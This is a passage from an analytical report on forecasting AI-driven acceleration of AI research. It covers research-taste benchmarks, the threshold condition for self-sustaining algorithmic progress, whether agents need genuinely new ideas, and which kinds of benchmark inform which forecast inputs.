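Superintelligence thus arrives about 19 months sooner, in late 2028 instead of mid-2030. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and it requires four assumptions:

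- For each point on the index, taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on TasteVal, where each experiment uses one GPU and scoring is quick and reliable.
- The rate since December 2025 continues for the whole forecast.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters, from 16 August 2026, are right.

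The measurement is also less precise than the table suggests. The 95% interval for the rate runs from one doubling every 3.1 points to one every 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's existing estimate of 8. TasteVal is some evidence for a faster rate, but it doesn't show that his estimate was wrong. After early results, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and Kokotajlo left his at 3.

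The version of TasteVal without a visible scoring rule weakly supports the first assumption. Removing the rule roughly halved the multipliers of both an older and a newer model. If messier problems always halve the multiplier, models reach a given level of taste only one doubling of the multiplier later, or about three months at the recent rate. But this evidence comes from two models and four tasks.

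Another experiment makes the third assumption look doubtful. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. Predicting scores is a useful part of taste, since a researcher who can predict a result needn't use compute to get it. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current pace, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. If one measured part of taste is improving this gradually, there is no good reason to assume the unmeasured parts are improving as fast as the compute multiplier.

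The shadow evaluations are evidence about some of those unmeasured parts, including deciding when to abandon an approach. But two papers aren't enough to estimate a growth rate, so a forecaster who takes them seriously still has to guess how much to slow the model's projected progress.

### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when better AI would keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power. The loop they study has three links. A more capable model increases research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. The process accelerates by itself if

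return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They also estimate, from the historical relationship between compute and the Epoch index, that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds 6.5 points to the index. The missing term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154.

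A model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to produce that gain.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the threshold with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code appeared in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09 per point, well below the threshold.

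The staff probably overestimated their gain, and faster staff don't increase research effort by the same factor, because experiments also need compute. For both reasons, the true average is lower than 0.09. But that average covers more than a year, and each new point may now be worth more than earlier ones were. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

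The threshold is uncertain too. They list another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Other things equal, that would raise the return to research to ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 0.07, below the estimate of 0.09. The threshold would rise instead if research effort has been growing faster than they assume. This is plausible, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

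Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second way for AI to help, because a researcher with better taste gets more out of each experiment. One doubling every 4.6 points is worth ln(2)/4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point, but only on the share of research spending that goes to experiments. The other part of the gain comes from the AI researchers themselves. If γ is how much more work each unit of their computing does per index point, the condition becomes

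0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + γ × (share spent on AI researchers) > 0.154.

Suppose a fully automated laboratory spends 60% of its budget on experiments and 40% on AI researchers, with γ = 0.21. The left side is 0.091 + 0.084 = 0.175, so progress sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that progress sustains itself for almost any split of the budget if γ is above about 0.21.

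The result changes if people still do some of the work. If a third of spending goes to human researchers, 40% to experiments and 27% to AI researchers, the same γ gives only 0.117. Even γ = 0.3 would give 0.141, which is still too low. Older estimates suggest that real budgets have looked more like this split. Salaries were about a third of the cost of training models in one study, and OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute on experiments in 2024. Under these assumptions, human-level taste in experiments would not be enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration while people remained a large part of the research budget.

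Both calculations also treat better algorithms as interchangeable with more compute. Some evidence suggests algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, a company that stopped adding chips would gain less from its automated researchers than the formula implies.

### Are new ideas necessary?

These models measure how much research AI does, but not whether any of it is new. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR argue that this omission matters. In their apple-picking model, agents can quickly collect the easy improvements to an algorithm, like apples on low branches, but then their returns diminish. More agents of the same kind would mostly compete for the remaining improvements. The agents would need to propose new ideas for progress to sustain itself.

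A ceiling on one part of the system can have the same effect. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run. If agents cut the compute for one of them tenfold, the whole run needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original compute, a 1.8-fold reduction. Even eliminating that process's compute entirely would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the basic design of a model.

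The benchmark results fit this argument fairly well. METR's agents soon stopped finding improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun, and no fundamentally new method came out of TasteVal or Prime Intellect's long runs.

On the other hand, recombining known ideas quickly may be enough to accelerate AI research. Ideas invented for the NanoGPT speedrun supplied only about a seventh of the progress in its first 77 records, measured in doublings of training speed. The rest came from borrowed or adapted ideas. The experts on TasteVal didn't invent anything. If much of human progress in AI has come from combining known ideas, machines that did this far faster could speed up that progress a great deal.

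There are also many combinations to test. A hundred published methods make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Testing every pair for an hour on one GPU would cost about $12,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Most combinations would be useless, and a one-hour test can't show what works in a large model, but a company could afford to test far more combinations than people ever have.

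*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns. Each improvement takes more work, but progress can still speed up if enough additional work gets done in the same time. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but agents work three times as fast, it arrives in two-thirds of the time. The acceleration sustains itself only if the extra speed comes from the improvements, not just from buying more chips, and continues from one generation of models to the next.

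Recombination could also lead to something new. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimise narrow benchmarks might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help it with much broader problems. Claude's 3SUM result shows that one new step in a mostly familiar argument can change the outcome.

Much of this disagreement is about how far ahead to forecast. Recombining existing ideas could plausibly double the pace of research for a few years by itself, since people have left many combinations untested. It is a weaker basis for forecasting a self-sustaining rise to superintelligence, because people invented many of the ideas that agents now borrow. If agents replaced those people, they would eventually have to invent new ideas themselves. Nobody knows how much progress existing ideas could support before then, and current benchmarks don't measure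 it.

### Which evidence fits which input

AI-written papers that pass blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, are another kind of evidence. Kirgis and colleagues list several. At a 2025 workshop, for example, one of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider this a weak measure. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

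Many forecasts rely on researchers handing whole projects to agents and using the results. Shadow evaluations come closer to testing this kind of delegation, and repeating them on enough papers could give an estimate of how often it works.

The table sets out what each type of test can contribute.

| Type of benchmark | What it controls | What it omits | Forecast input it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
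| Mined benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified | Every model gets the same tasks and tests | Protection from recall; choosing problems and designing experiments | The past trend in routine coding |
| Private code and recent issues | Recall of published fixes, if the code or issue is new to the model | Equal difficulty between sets; work without a stated goal | How much memory inflates coding scores |
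| Tasks written for the test | Copying of existing fixes; often partial success as well | Problems that nobody has solved | How close agents are to automated coding, and how reliable they are |
| Time-horizon suites | Task length, in human working time | Reliable results above 16 hours; most messy work | The date of an automated coder, if no essential skill is missing |
| Replication suites | The correct result, which the grader already knows | Choosing the question; judging a result that has no published answer | How fast agents can implement and run experiments |
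| Open-ended optimisation, such as the NanoGPT speedrun | The goal and the measure of success | Whether gains hold in larger models; choosing the goal | How soon returns diminish, and whether agents find new methods |
| Tests of experimental taste, such as TasteVal | Coding ability, by giving every researcher the same coder | Choosing problems; large and parallel experiments | How fast taste improves, and how much compute it saves |
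| Blind peer review | Reviewers' bias against AI authors | Failed submissions; thorough checking | Whether success is possible, but not how often it happens |
| Shadow evaluations | Access to the answer; the graders' expertise | Blind grading; so far, a large sample and people doing the same task | How often companies could delegate a whole research project |
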